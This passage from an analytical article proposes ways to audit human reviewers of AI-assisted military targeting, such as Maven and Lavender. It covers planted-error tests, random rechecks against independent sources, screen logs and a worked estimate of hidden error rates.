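| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers ever refuse | A good list and a lazy reviewer both give a low rate | No regular figures for Maven or the Israeli systems |
| Time per target | Whether a check was physically possible | An open folder may go unread, and an average hides the quickest cases | Journalists' accounts from Gaza, from 20 seconds to five hours |
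| Planted errors | The share of mistakes that reviewers catch | Planted errors may be easier than real ones | Results from experiments, none from a working target cell |
| Random rechecks against independent data | How many approved targets were wrong | The second source may copy the first | One check of Lavender's list, known only from officers who spoke to +972 |
| Logs of what the reviewer saw | Whether a warning or a date was on the screen | A display is no proof of attention | The Vincennes data in the 1988 inquiry, nothing comparable for Maven |

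The measures work better together. Suppose staff plant 50 wrong targets in a list and reviewers catch 20 of them, or 40 per cent. The reviewers also reject 2 per cent of the real nominations. If those rejections are correct and the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, then about 5 per cent of the real nominations were wrong and 3 per cent got through. Judged by the rejection rate alone, the list would have seemed to contain few errors. With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so a command would need to repeat the test.

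Airport security already tests screeners this way. Software inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A target cell would need a stronger safeguard, because a planted target that reviewers miss must never reach a weapon. The test is safest in a rehearsal, or on a list from which staff remove the planted entries before anyone assigns aircraft.

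Random rechecks measure how often the whole process approves a wrong target. If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen approved targets and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. In a campaign of 13,000 targets, that could still mean up to 130 wrong ones. The auditors have to use sources that the original reviewers did not, such as new photographs or local business listings, or they will confirm the same mistakes.

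Logs are most useful after something has gone wrong. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want decision-support systems to keep records that people can audit, including the model's written reasoning. A record of which images, dates and warnings the reviewer opened would be more reliable than the model's explanation, and would answer several open questions about Minab.

Outsiders currently cannot even tell which strikes involved the software, with rare exceptions. Airwars describes one, a set of American strikes in 2024 after an attack on a base in Jordan. Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify the targets, the first such public statement about particular strikes. More than a year later, the Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty.

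At the May hearing, Cooper invited senators and their staff to Tampa to see how Central Command's targeting process works. They would learn more by asking for six months of results from tests with planted errors than by watching a shift of people who know they are being observed.
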